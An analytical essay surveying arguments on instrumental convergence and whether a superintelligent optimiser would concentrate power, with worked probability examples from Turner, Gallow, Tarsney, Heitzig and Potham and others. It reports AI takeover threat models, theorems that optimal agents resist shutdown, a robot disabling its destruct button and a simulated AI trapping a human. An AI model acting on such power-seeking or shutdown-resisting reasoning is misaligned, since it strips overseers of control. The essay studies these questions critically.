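A controller has more to do if an arrangement has to last for a billion years. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI would want to secure its position against everybody else. They imagine it having many strange preferences, none of which is best satisfied by leaving humans happy and free.

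Such an AI would prefer to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because its preferences can never be fully satisfied and sharing would leave it fewer resources. It would want to stop humans from building a rival. It would also favour plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, because such plans are more reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to build infrastructure that could withstand a pandemic or a nuclear explosion, and suggest self-replicating factories on the sea floor that run on geothermal power.

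Much of this case depends on how small risks add up over long periods. If other parties have a 1 per cent chance each year of overturning an arrangement, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. An agent that wants paperclips to exist for a billion years would therefore have a strong reason to remove anyone who could interfere.

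A perfect search doesn't face that risk. It needs a future in which nobody interferes, even if somebody could. It is physically possible for rivals to keep their armies for a billion years and never attack the paperclips. That future would score the same as one in which a single ruler had disarmed them, unless the metal in their tanks could be used for the goal.

We could change the search so that it ranks each arrangement by how well it would survive a range of possible disturbances. That seems a fair reading of what it means for an arrangement to last, since one that survives only through continued luck is hardly stable. But the case for persistence depends on this addition to the search.

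Even with this change, it isn't obvious that one holder is safer than many. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a coalition of superintelligences that had agreed to divide the available resources would keep newcomers out, because its members would not want to divide the resources further. This explains why the coalition would be closed, but not why it would shrink to one member. If a hundred equal members continued to make their own decisions, power would still be spread out. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that complete security may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes a lot of resources.

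A single controller is also a single point of failure. Suppose any one of ten independent caretakers can preserve an arrangement, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing during a century. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten for a caretaker working alone. A central controller could make copies of itself, but a mistake in its instructions might make them all fail at once. An optimiser looking for a durable end state would have to weigh that risk against the risk of quarrels among the ten.

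### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises an objection that isn't specific to any one of these mechanisms. Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that we can't assess this premise without an account of what it means to promote a goal, and he finds that neither of the existing accounts supports it.

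On the more familiar account, an action promotes a goal by making success more likely than it would be under some baseline. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the post only if he does nothing. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote his goal, yet it can't raise his chances above the baseline, since it is the baseline. Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

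Sharadin then divides Bostrom's premise into two comparisons. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but this is a threat only if an agent has to choose between the two. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more worrying, but many goals give no such reason. Somebody who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin allows that having extreme resources may be better for an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, but he denies that this makes it better to pursue them, because the attempt is harder and can fail in more ways.

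This part of the objection doesn't apply to a search over end states, because the search takes no action that needs a baseline and already compares each state with every alternative. The search also doesn't face the risks of pursuing resources, so for open-ended goals the remaining comparison is the one on which Sharadin is willing to make concessions.

On Sharadin's other account of promotion, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. His example is Sia, who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach. A world in which she has counted 99 per cent of the grains fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. This account bears directly on the search, because ordering worlds by fit is the same as ranking end states by a goal. Sharadin argues that a world in which an agent holds extreme resources is not a better fit unless the goal itself calls for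 them. Once Sia has counted every grain, her goal is fully satisfied whether she owns the galaxy or nothing.

He is right that holding resources adds nothing to the score, but using them still can. In the digits-of-pi example, the best reachable state presumably contains an enormous amount of matter that stores digits, because more matter can store more of them. As with the chess machines, though, a state with a single owner would rank higher only if sole ownership raised the score, for instance by freeing metal that a million separate owners would have used for locks.

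## For how many goals would the claim hold?

The strong form is a claim about most goals. Nobody can list every possible goal and check each one, so writers on instrumental convergence usually draw goals at random and ask how often a result holds. The simplest method uses a symmetric distribution, which favours no end state over another. The question then becomes how many end states there are of each kind.

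### Counting end states

Suppose we draw a goal by giving each reachable end state a random score, with no ties. The distribution over goals is symmetric if swapping the scores of any two states always gives an equally likely goal.

Take two states, A and B. If a goal ranks A first, swapping the two scores gives an equally likely goal that ranks B first, so A and B have the same chance of coming first. We could have picked any two states, so all of them have the same chance. Exactly one state comes first, so the chances add up to 1, and each state's chance is 1 divided by the number of reachable states. As before, let R be the set of reachable end states, C the part of R in which power is concentrated, and top(g) the state that goal g ranks first. Adding up the chances of all the states in C gives

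P(top(g) is in C) = |C| / |R|

where |C| and |R| are the numbers of states in each set. If power is concentrated in 70 of 100 reachable states, the strong form holds for 70 per cent of goals.

This derivation does not depend on what the states contain. If 70 of the 100 states had an odd number of giraffes, 70 per cent of goals would favour one of those states. Arguments about competition for iron or the resources used by rival armies make no difference unless these things affect which states are reachable. They apply to goals for which more of something is better, whereas a random ranking is no more likely to place a world with a million paperclips close to a world with a million and one than to place any other two worlds close together.

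The answer also depends on how finely we describe the states, even if the world itself is the same. Suppose we split each of the 30 dispersed states into ten variants, differing only in the flags that local councils fly. There are now 300 dispersed states and 70 concentrated ones, so the share falls to 70/370, or about 19 per cent. If we split the concentrated states instead, the share rises to 700/730, or about 96 per cent.

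Perhaps few goals depend on flags. If the ten variants of a state always received almost the same score, they would rank close together, and the share would go back to about 70 per cent. But the distribution would no longer be symmetric, because it would treat two variants of one state differently from two unrelated states. We therefore have to decide which differences can affect a goal's scores, and we can't decide that by counting.

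The most detailed description would give the position of every particle, and most configurations described this way may contain no power holder at all. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and in only 24 are the four suits kept together, each running from ace to king. A government, like a sorted pack, needs its parts arranged in particular ways, while a cloud of dust remains one under almost any rearrangement. The search can't discard such states for being unlikely, because its list includes everything that is physically possible. If we add 9,900 states of dust and rubble to the original 100, power is concentrated in only 0.7 per cent of the total, though still in 70 per cent of the states where anybody holds power. Both the strong form and the opposite claim, that power would be spread out, then fail for nearly every goal.

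Goals that ignore who holds power need a different count, because they produce ties. Suppose we describe each end state by its contents, such as its paperclips and paintings, and by who controls them. There are 100 possible contents. Forty are reachable only if one party is in control, ten only if many parties are, and fifty either way. If a goal ranks the contents at random, its first choice requires concentrated power 40 per cent of the time and dispersed power 10 per cent of the time. In the other half of cases, the first choice is reachable either way, so the two kinds of end state tie. The practical arguments for concentration matter again here, since they bear on which contents are reachable without a single controller. Whether the strong form holds for "most" goals depends on how we count the ties.

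### The theorem about optimal policies

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing one distribution over goals by starting with any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Their main theorem is about an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, so only the state or cycle of states it settles into matters.

Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to terminal state A, or right, which leads to a choice between terminal states B and C. A reward function gives 5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three states. The agent should turn left in the two where A gets the 5, and right in the four where B or C gets it. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the reassigned reward functions, in which turning right wins four to two.

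The proof of the general result pairs up reward functions. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any reward function that makes left strictly better into one that makes right strictly better. Right is therefore better for at least as many reward functions as left is, and state C adds further cases where right is better. The argument works for any reward function we start with, including one that rewards only A. That function makes left better, but two of its three versions, those that reward only B or only C, make right better.

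In general, let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, meaning that we can turn D′ into part of D by swapping the labels of some states. Suppose also that the other patterns worth considering share no states with D or D′. Then, by the theorem, the best pattern lies in D for at least as many of the reassigned reward functions as it does in D′. If some pattern in D outside the copy is best for some reward function, the best pattern lies in D for strictly more of them. One consequence is that an optimal agent tends not to settle in any particular state, because the alternatives together form a larger set.

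Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player round a maze. They keep the rules of movement but discard the score. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays forever in a "game over" state that shows the final configuration. In the position they consider, going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns within reach. An optimal player therefore doesn't go left for most reward functions, even though few of these functions resemble the game's real score. Since designers often represent shutting down an agent as a terminal state, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

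This result is about which way an agent turns, and it is less informative about where the agent ends up. "Game over" screens differ in the configuration they show, so many of the states that a surviving player can reach are other "game over" screens. Suppose going left leads to one such screen, while the other directions lead to 900 more and to 99 positions in which the player can stay alive forever. If these 1,000 states are ranked at random, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the player should avoid going left. There is also a 90.1 per cent chance that the top-ranked state is a "game over" screen, so most players who avoid going left still die later.

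Power could work the same way. An agent might gain control of a planet because this lets it choose among thousands of final arrangements, and then choose one in which nobody controls anything. The student who goes straight to college, though trade school would leave her more options, shows that the path to the best end state isn't always the one that keeps the most options open. Turner and colleagues also point out that their result about single states doesn't rule out an agent passing through a state. For example, a robot that tends not to stay in the centre of a room forever may still cross it.

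The tendency not to settle in any particular state applies to powerful states too. If an agent could end as absolute emperor, as a hermit or as a heap of dust, most reassignments of its rewards would lead it to end as something other than emperor. The theorem implies a tendency to end in the larger set of states, but it doesn't establish which set is larger. To get the strong form from it, we would have to show that the end states with concentrated power, taken together, form a larger set than the rest.

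The vote also gives every reassignment equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some than others. For 100 end states with different scores, there are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ reassignments. If we start with a goal that ranks worlds by how many paperclips they contain, nearly all its reassignments are strange goals that might rank a world of paperclips between two worlds without any. So if the claim holds for a large majority of these goals, we learn little about whether it holds for the goals that people can describe.

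### Goals about whole histories

The result also depends on what goals assign utility to. Critics of the theorem have pointed out that the tendency disappears if we assign random utilities to whole histories, which record everything that happened, including each of the agent's actions. Every history that begins with shutdown then has a matching history that begins with survival, so random goals favour neither.

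A panel with four lights, all off, shows why. An agent makes four button presses, each of which normally switches one light on or off. Its first press must be button 1 or button 2. Button 1 turns on the first light and jams the panel, so later presses have no effect. Button 2 turns on the second light and leaves the panel working for the other three presses.

If the goal ranks only the final picture, jamming the panel allows one picture and keeping it working allows eight, so a random ranking favours button 2 with probability 8/9, or about 89 per cent. If the goal ranks the whole sequence of pictures, a working panel allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences and a jammed one allows one, so the probability rises to 64/65, or about 98 per cent. But if the goal also ranks the presses themselves, a jammed panel also allows 64 sequences, because the agent can still press any button even though nothing lights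 up, and the probability falls to exactly 50 per cent. Turner found the same pattern in a similar example, and observed that the best behaviour for random goals of the last kind would look like random twitching.

One critic pointed out that we can add a log to any world that records the agent's actions and affects nothing else. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, and the tendency to avoid shutdown vanishes. Yet it seems absurd that such a log could make survival less useful.

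Turner replied that the log changes nothing unless goals can depend on it. The original goals all ignore what the log records, so they favour survival as often as they did without it. The tendency disappears only if we draw new goals that treat every entry in the log as something that might matter in its own right. He argued that the goals people actually specify usually have a simpler structure, in which the same kind of thing earns a reward whenever it happens, so an agent benefits from protecting whatever produces the reward. He suggested, but did not prove, that if we gave simpler goals more weight, those that favour power might have most of the total.

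The same puzzle affects the strong form, even though it ranks end states rather than histories. If the laws of physics are reversible, two different histories can't end with all the particles in exactly the same positions and motions. Counting end states in that much detail therefore amounts to counting histories, and a goal might reward the traces left by an empire that fell a thousand years ago. If we describe end states more coarsely, we have to choose which traces to ignore.

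Turner's reply is reasonable, but it gives up the symmetric distribution, so the counting formula no longer applies. To weight goals by simplicity, we need a language in which to measure it, much as Yudkowsky's test for convergence counts goals that a short computer program can express. We then have to work out which end states those goals favour. Simple goals often give an agent a use for power, but the end states they favour may not concentrate it. For example, the goal "as much hydrogen as possible" might be best satisfied by a cloud with nobody in it.

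### Random desires and a choice of acts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's convergence thesis by choosing a superintelligent agent's desires at random. The agent, like Sharadin's, is called Sia. Gallow represents her desires by assigning each possible world a number for how well it would satisfy them.

Gallow makes three assumptions about how we draw these numbers. On average, every world satisfies Sia equally well. Each number is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it. And knowing how much she likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

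He then proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to take over the world and the other is to dance. If we subtract the average from every world's score, each score is as likely to be positive as negative. The difference between the expected utilities of two acts is a weighted sum of these scores, so it too is as likely to be positive as negative.

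With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow mostly considers "grand-world" decisions, in which two different acts can't lead to the same world because each world includes the fact of what Sia did. In a grand-world decision between n acts, each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best. With three acts, that chance is at least 25 per cent, because each act has a 50 per cent chance of beating each rival, and learning that it has beaten one makes it no less likely to beat the other.

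One of the three biases Gallow finds is towards acts that leave less to chance. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds the act might bring about. An act that is certain to lead to one world has a standard deviation of σ, while an act that might lead to any of four equally likely worlds has a standard deviation of σ/2. Acts with a larger standard deviation rank first more often, and also last more often. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of ranking first.

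Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or adopt new desires that will lead her to choose a. Keeping them gives her whichever of two worlds she prefers, while changing them gives her one fixed world. When her scores for all three worlds come from the same distribution, the fixed world is the best of the three only a third of the time.

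For a similar reason, Sia tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. In one example, she is offered a new prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, and her desires for them all come from the same distribution, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so the probability that she waits is 90 per cent.

However, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better thinking or new technology. Keeping more choices open can conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can either stay alive for certain, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin by playing and differ in when they stop. All else being equal, an agent who picks a whole plan at the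 start is therefore much more likely to play. Better thinking and technology may also make the future harder for Sia to predict, in which case the bias against chance makes her slightly less likely to pursue them.

Even where he finds a bias, it only makes some acts more likely than average. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

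A reader of the paper objected that Gallow had compared the wrong things. Suppose Sia can make a million small changes to the world, or spend her first move improving her technology so that each later change is much larger. Any given plan with the improvement is equally likely to beat or lose to any given plan without it. But nearly all the best plans might still begin with the improvement, just as someone who holds 900,000 of a million lottery tickets will probably win even though each ticket has the same chance.

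The reader suggested a model in which a thousand numbers describe the world, Sia acts a million times, and goals give similar worlds similar scores. In a smaller version, a marker starts at 0 on a line and Sia has ten moves. Each move shifts the marker by one place, or by ten places if she spends the first move improving her technology. Without the improvement, she can reach anywhere from −10 to 10, and with it she can get close to anywhere from −90 to 90. If the place she wants the marker to end up is equally likely to be anywhere in the wider range, the chance that she can't reach it without the improvement is about eight in nine. A goal that doesn't mention technology therefore usually gives her a reason to improve it.

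Gallow replied that a case like this involves two opposing biases. An act that opens up more choices belongs to more plans, but those plans may also be less predictable, and he said he didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader answered that we can make the world fully predictable and give Sia the same number of choices either way, which removes both biases but leaves the improvement just as valuable. This answer seems right. Gallow's theorem about pairs of plans is correct, but it doesn't rule out convergence on a first step.

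Neither side of this exchange gives the strong form much support. The search faces something like a decision with one act for every end state, where each act brings about its state with certainty. All three of Gallow's biases disappear because the acts leave nothing to chance, the search has no desires to preserve, and it has no later choices to make. If the scores come from the same distribution, each state then has an equal chance of scoring highest, which is the counting result again. The reader's model shows why an agent would want better tools on the way to its favourite place on the line, but the marker's final position doesn't depend on who still owns those tools.

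### How far power can be ranked

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions than Gallow about how we draw goals, and his conclusions are more favourable to the idea that agents seek power. He requires only that the distribution over goals be symmetric, that it give every region of possible goals a positive probability, and that it almost never produce an agent that likes all outcomes equally. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. Its options at any point are a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome.

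He calls something a convergent goal in the weak sense if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as to reject it, whatever distribution we use within those limits. It is convergent in the strict sense if the agent is more likely to choose it than to reject it, and in the absolute sense if the agent chooses it with probability 1. He then tests four ways one position might give an agent more power than another.

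| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
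| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

Inclusion can't hurt an agent, because the larger set still contains its favourite lottery from the smaller one. For some goals, an additional lottery is strictly better, so on balance goals favour the larger set. Interiority helps every agent with a preference, because the agent can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Tarsney's example is an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power.

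Both relations are hard to satisfy, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. The permuted versions allow for this by ignoring which outcomes an agent can affect. But having more lotteries after relabelling doesn't guarantee that random agents will favour a position. Suppose option X gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while option Y gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 in X turns its lottery into the first of Y's, so Y offers everything the relabelled X does and one lottery more. Yet an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses X, an agent with the opposite preference chooses Y, and the two preferences are equally likely.

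Tarsney also argues that inclusion covers survival. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, while a living one could presumably produce the same result by doing nothing, so staying alive keeps that lottery and adds others. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, but the two disagree mainly about what counts as the same outcome. In a grand-world decision, dying and living idly lead to different worlds, and Sia may care which she gets. Surviving then doesn't give her every lottery that death offers, so inclusion never applies. Tarsney's assumption, which he describes as an idealisation, has the same effect as letting goals rank the pictures on the panel but not the buttons the agent pressed.

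He then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are two positions and ten possible outcomes. An agent in the first position can eliminate any one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. An agent in the second can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

An easily pleased agent might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from raising the chance of a good one. An agent that is hard to please might value a single outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 3/12 by raising the chance of that outcome and only 1/9 by eliminating another. We can draw either sort of agent from a symmetric distribution, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which position random agents would choose. Tarsney's assumptions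 don't quite allow distributions that contain only one sort of agent, but they allow distributions as close to that as we like, which is enough for the proof.

An idealised optimiser avoids this problem. It is certain to return the end state that the goal rates highest, so how highly the goal rates the runner-up makes no difference.

The difficulty also affects agents less the closer they can get to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No position can be better for an expected utility maximiser, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility. An agent with a good chance of gaining it might accept large losses or risks if it would otherwise have little influence. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis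 may predict very little in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't expect anything like absolute power.

A person can have absolute power in this sense without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that any of them would give way to another's suggestion. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, he expects power to be at least partly rivalrous, but he leaves open exactly when gaining it means taking it from others.

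An idealised optimiser that can return any state on its list also has the ability to bring about any outcome. Tarsney's argument explains why an agent with almost any goal would want that ability, but not what the agent would do with it. If the agent most preferred a universe of dust, it could use its absolute power once to bring that about, and afterwards nobody would hold any power.

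## Which goals would leave power spread out?

Few people would want a universe of dust, or most of the other end states that a random goal might rank first. People's actual goals are easier to sort into kinds than random ones, and some would allow more than one party to hold power.

Suppose a world has ten equal plots of land. An automated factory that serves the goal controls k of them, and many small owners share the other 10 − k. For simplicity, assume the small owners can overrule the factory unless it has at least six plots, so power is concentrated when k ≥ 6 and spread out otherwise.

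The goal "as many paperclips as possible" ranks k = 10 first, because every plot adds clips. This holds even if each extra plot adds less than the one before. If the score were ln k, the natural logarithm of k, the second plot would add 0.69 and the tenth only 0.11, but k = 10 would still score highest.

If the goal is instead 3,000 clips a year and each plot yields 1,000, three plots are enough. The eight splits from k = 3 to k = 10 therefore tie for first place. If we pick one of them at random, the factory has a majority with probability 5/8 and owns everything with probability 1/8.

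Now suppose the score is ln k + ln(10 − k), so that the small owners' land counts as much as the factory's. Adding two logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so the best split is the one with the largest k × (10 − k). That is k = 5, where the product is 25. At k = 9 the product is only 9, and at k = 10 it is 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so no split is worse than one that leaves the small owners with nothing.

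Giving other people's land some weight may not be enough to keep the land divided. If the score were k + 0.9 × (10 − k), each plot would still be worth slightly more if the factory owned it, and the factory would end up with all ten. The logarithms prevent this by making each side's first few plots worth far more than its last few.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The five-in-eight figure depends on how many plots the goal requires. If one plot were enough, ten splits would tie, and the factory would have a majority in half of them. If the goal required six plots, the factory would have a majority in all the tied splits.

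The result also depends on how we break ties. Suppose there are nine small owners, and we count every way of assigning the ten plots to particular owners. If the factory holds three plots, the other seven can be divided among the nine owners in many ways, whereas there is only one way to give the factory everything. Among the assignments that give the factory at least three plots, it has a majority in only about 0.2 per cent. A satisfiable goal gives an idealised optimiser no reason either to concentrate power or to spread it out, so the tie-break alone determines the result.

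A common reply is that satisfiable goals have no limit in practice, because an agent can never be sure it has succeeded. Suppose each plot has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. With three plots, the factory has a 73 per cent chance of meeting its target. Four plots raise the chance to 95 per cent and five to 99 per cent. Going from nine plots to ten cuts the chance of missing the target from about three in a million to about four in ten million. An agent that cares only about its chance of success therefore has a reason to take the tenth plot, just as it would if it wanted as many clips as possible.

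This reply assumes that taking land carries no risk of its own. If each seizure had a one in 100,000 chance of starting a war that ruined the factory, the ninth plot would be worth taking and the tenth would not. We could also give the agent a more modest goal, such as a 99 per cent chance of meeting the target, which five plots provide. But the agent might doubt its own figures. If the true failure rate were 20 per cent, it would need seven plots, which is a majority.

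The reply doesn't apply to an optimiser that is certain. In some of the end states on its list, the factory has three plots and all of them keep working. Those states satisfy the goal completely, so a fourth plot can't improve the score, and the eight splits still tie. Uncertainty matters to the search only if the goal requires a margin of safety.

### Limits of place, time and method

A goal might count only the paperclips on four of the ten plots. The factory then needs those four, and who owns the other six doesn't affect the score unless they contain something useful. If they contain coal that would raise output on the four, the best end state uses that coal, for the same reason that the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model strips resources from regions it doesn't care about.

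A deadline limits which materials an optimiser can use, because they have to arrive in time. If a goal ranks states by the number of paperclips one year from now, land more than a light-year away can't affect the score, because nothing travels faster than light. Every way of dividing that land therefore scores the same. This gives people on Earth little protection, since light crosses the planet's diameter in about a twentieth of a second and a one-year deadline leaves the whole planet within reach.

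Some goals rule out certain methods. Suppose the factory starts with two plots, and the goal is to make as many clips as possible without taking land from anyone who refuses to sell. This restriction affects the search only if the goal ranks whole histories, or end states that contain a record of who refused. The rule could severely limit a real factory, which would have to stop at five plots if the owners of only three others were willing to sell. But in some physically possible futures every owner agrees to sell, so the search can return k = 10 without breaking the rule.

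A ban on a method therefore changes the best end state only if no permitted method can reach the original one. A ban on an outcome, such as "nobody may control more than five plots", is more reliable because it rules out the concentrated states directly. It must cover control as well as ownership, because otherwise two factories with separate owners could take orders from the same office.

### Goals that value dispersed power

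The most direct way to spread power is to make doing so part of the goal. Heitzig and Potham designed an objective that rewards an AI system for increasing human power and distributing it fairly. The system considers a wide range of goals each person might have, without trying to guess which ones she actually has. For each goal, it estimates V, the probability that she would achieve it, given her habits, her mistakes and other people's likely behaviour.

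Her power, measured in bits, is

W = log₂(sum of V^ζ over all her possible goals)

where ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If she can choose among eight goals and be sure of achieving whichever she picks, the sum is 8 and her power is 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 makes reliable choices count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

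The robot then combines everybody's power into a single score. Leaving out an exponent that discourages trading power now for power later, the score is

U = −(sum of 2^(−ξW) over all people)

where ξ (xi) sets how much weight goes to the people with least power. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1. Suppose two people share the ten plots and each plot gives its owner one bit of power. An equal split scores −(1/32 + 1/32), or about −0.06. A split of nine and one scores about −0.50, and giving everything to one person scores about −1.00. The objective therefore favours the equal split, like the goal with two logarithms.

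Heitzig and Potham consider one bit per unit plausible when the resource is money, because its owner can pay other people to make independent choices in her favour. But they also note that if power grows steeply enough with resources, the objective favours an unequal split or even full concentration. For example, suppose all ten plots together give their owner ten bits, but nine or fewer give none. Giving one person everything then scores about −1, which is better than the −2 for an equal split.

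Their follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, works out how far the formula protects the weakest. Suppose everybody has one bit of power, which is a choice between two goals, and one person loses hers. If no more than 2^ξ − 1 other people benefit, no increase in their power can make up for her loss. With ξ = 1, this protects her from a trade that benefits one other person, but ξ would have to be about 33 to protect her from one that benefits eight billion.

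Heitzig and Potham also tried the 2025 version in a small simulation in which a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, though it had no information about which square the person wanted to reach. The simulation had only one person, so it didn't test how the robot would divide power among several.

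A more serious gap in the objective, as a way to prevent concentration, is that it measures only human power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might inadvertently gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries only it can understand. In their analysis, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help.

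Suppose a robot runs the factory and uses eight plots so productively that each small owner can achieve more goals than if the owners farmed all ten. The objective would then favour k = 8. The owners would share plenty of options evenly, but a machine they couldn't remove would control most of the land. Whether that counts as concentrated power depends on whether a pause button is enough to overrule the machine. To spread control reliably, a goal has to include the share held by the process that carries it out, as ln k + ln(10 − k) does.

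### Does competition produce a single winner?

Even if power starts out spread among many parties, competition might leave one of them with all of it. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) investigated whether two agents get in each other's way when their goals are unrelated. They placed two simulated agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. Each agent's goal assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions, and Harris and Suo drew the two goals independently.

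They trained the human agent first, while the AI agent moved at random. Then they froze the human agent's behaviour and trained the AI agent against it, because they assumed an AI system would learn much faster than a person. Finally, they calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions. POWER here means the agent's average future reward over many pairs of goals.

The main result is the correlation between the two agents' POWER across positions. It would be 1 if the same positions were always good for both, and −1 if one agent's gain always matched the other's loss, as when two owners divide ten plots. On a grid of nine squares, the correlation was about −0.5. When Harris and Suo gave the agents identical goals instead, it rose to 1. The agents' POWER stopped being negatively correlated only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

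Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 squares. The correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents, which gave little weight to later rewards, and −0.32 for far-sighted agents. They then added a rule that the two agents couldn't occupy the same square, and both figures became −0.45. The rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both did better by keeping apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents because the AI agent could now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The AI agent's POWER was highest in exactly the positions where it could do this.

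The experiments show that unrelated goals can produce rivalry, but some of that rivalry comes from the experimental design. Each agent's rewards depend on the other's position, so an agent can disrupt the other's plans just by moving. If the human agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, the AI agent couldn't have affected them in the version without blocking. The AI agent's opponent also never adapted. The correlations, between −0.32 and −0.54, are well short of −1, so many positions suit both agents. Harris and Suo describe their findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

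Even complete rivalry doesn't imply a single winner. Stavrianos's theorem about games with a constant total reward fixes only the sum of the players' powers when they all play well. If two players' powers must sum to 10, the theorem allows a split of 5 and 5 as well as 10 and 0.

To get a single winner, a model needs some way for an advantage to grow. *Mean field model of a game for power* (2018) has one. In the case it analyses, m players each hold a share p of the total power, and after each round of conflict a player's share becomes

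p × (m − 2 + p) / (m − 2 + L)

where L is the sum of the squares of all the shares. Players with a share above L gain, and players below it lose. The players' order never changes, and those who start exactly equal stay equal. Apart from such ties, the player who starts with the most power wins.

With two players, the rule squares the ratio of their shares in every round. If they start with 51 and 49 per cent, the leader has more than 99 per cent after seven rounds. But if both players' holdings grew by the same percentage each round, the split would stay at 51 to 49. If large holdings were harder to manage, the split would move towards equality. Whether competition produces one winner therefore depends on whether being bigger helps a party grow faster than its rivals.

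### Could many centres of power last?

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, thinks a world with many centres of power could last, while plex, who has worked in AI safety for about ten years, thinks such a world is unstable. They discussed this in a 2025 conversation, and SayIt, an online archive of transcripts, published the text.

According to plex, more capable agents tend to dominate, because an agent that sees further ahead can steer events more effectively, including towards positions from which it can steer better still. The example plex gives is the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels whose spaceships are run by machine Minds. If the Minds competed for power, those that devoted fewer resources to their human passengers would slowly outcompete the rest. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would only make each Mind look for the way to comply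 that used the fewest resources.

A small difference in growth rates is enough to concentrate power if it lasts. Suppose two Minds each start with five plots. One grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, because the slower one looks after its passengers. After about 225 years, the first has nine tenths of all the plots, without attacking anyone.

We might try to prevent this by building only bounded systems, which limit what they try to achieve, but plex doesn't expect boundedness to last. A fairly powerful system with some say in its own development will tend to become more capable and influential, and owners will make more money from systems with fewer limits. There is also no clear line between cooperating and cheating, and a company can hide how far it has moved towards unbounded systems much more easily than others can find out.

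Tang accepts part of this. She agrees that a community with no way to punish an aggressor will lose to a rival that kept its resources for itself. Her plan is to build defences before the most powerful systems exist. People would first learn to control the AI they already have, such as recommendation systems, and use it to improve cooperation between communities. Those communities would then create local stewards, called Kamis, that each care only about their own community. The stewards' rules would have to withstand manipulation, even by groups of otherwise well-behaved participants, and technology that favours defence over attack would make them easier to protect.

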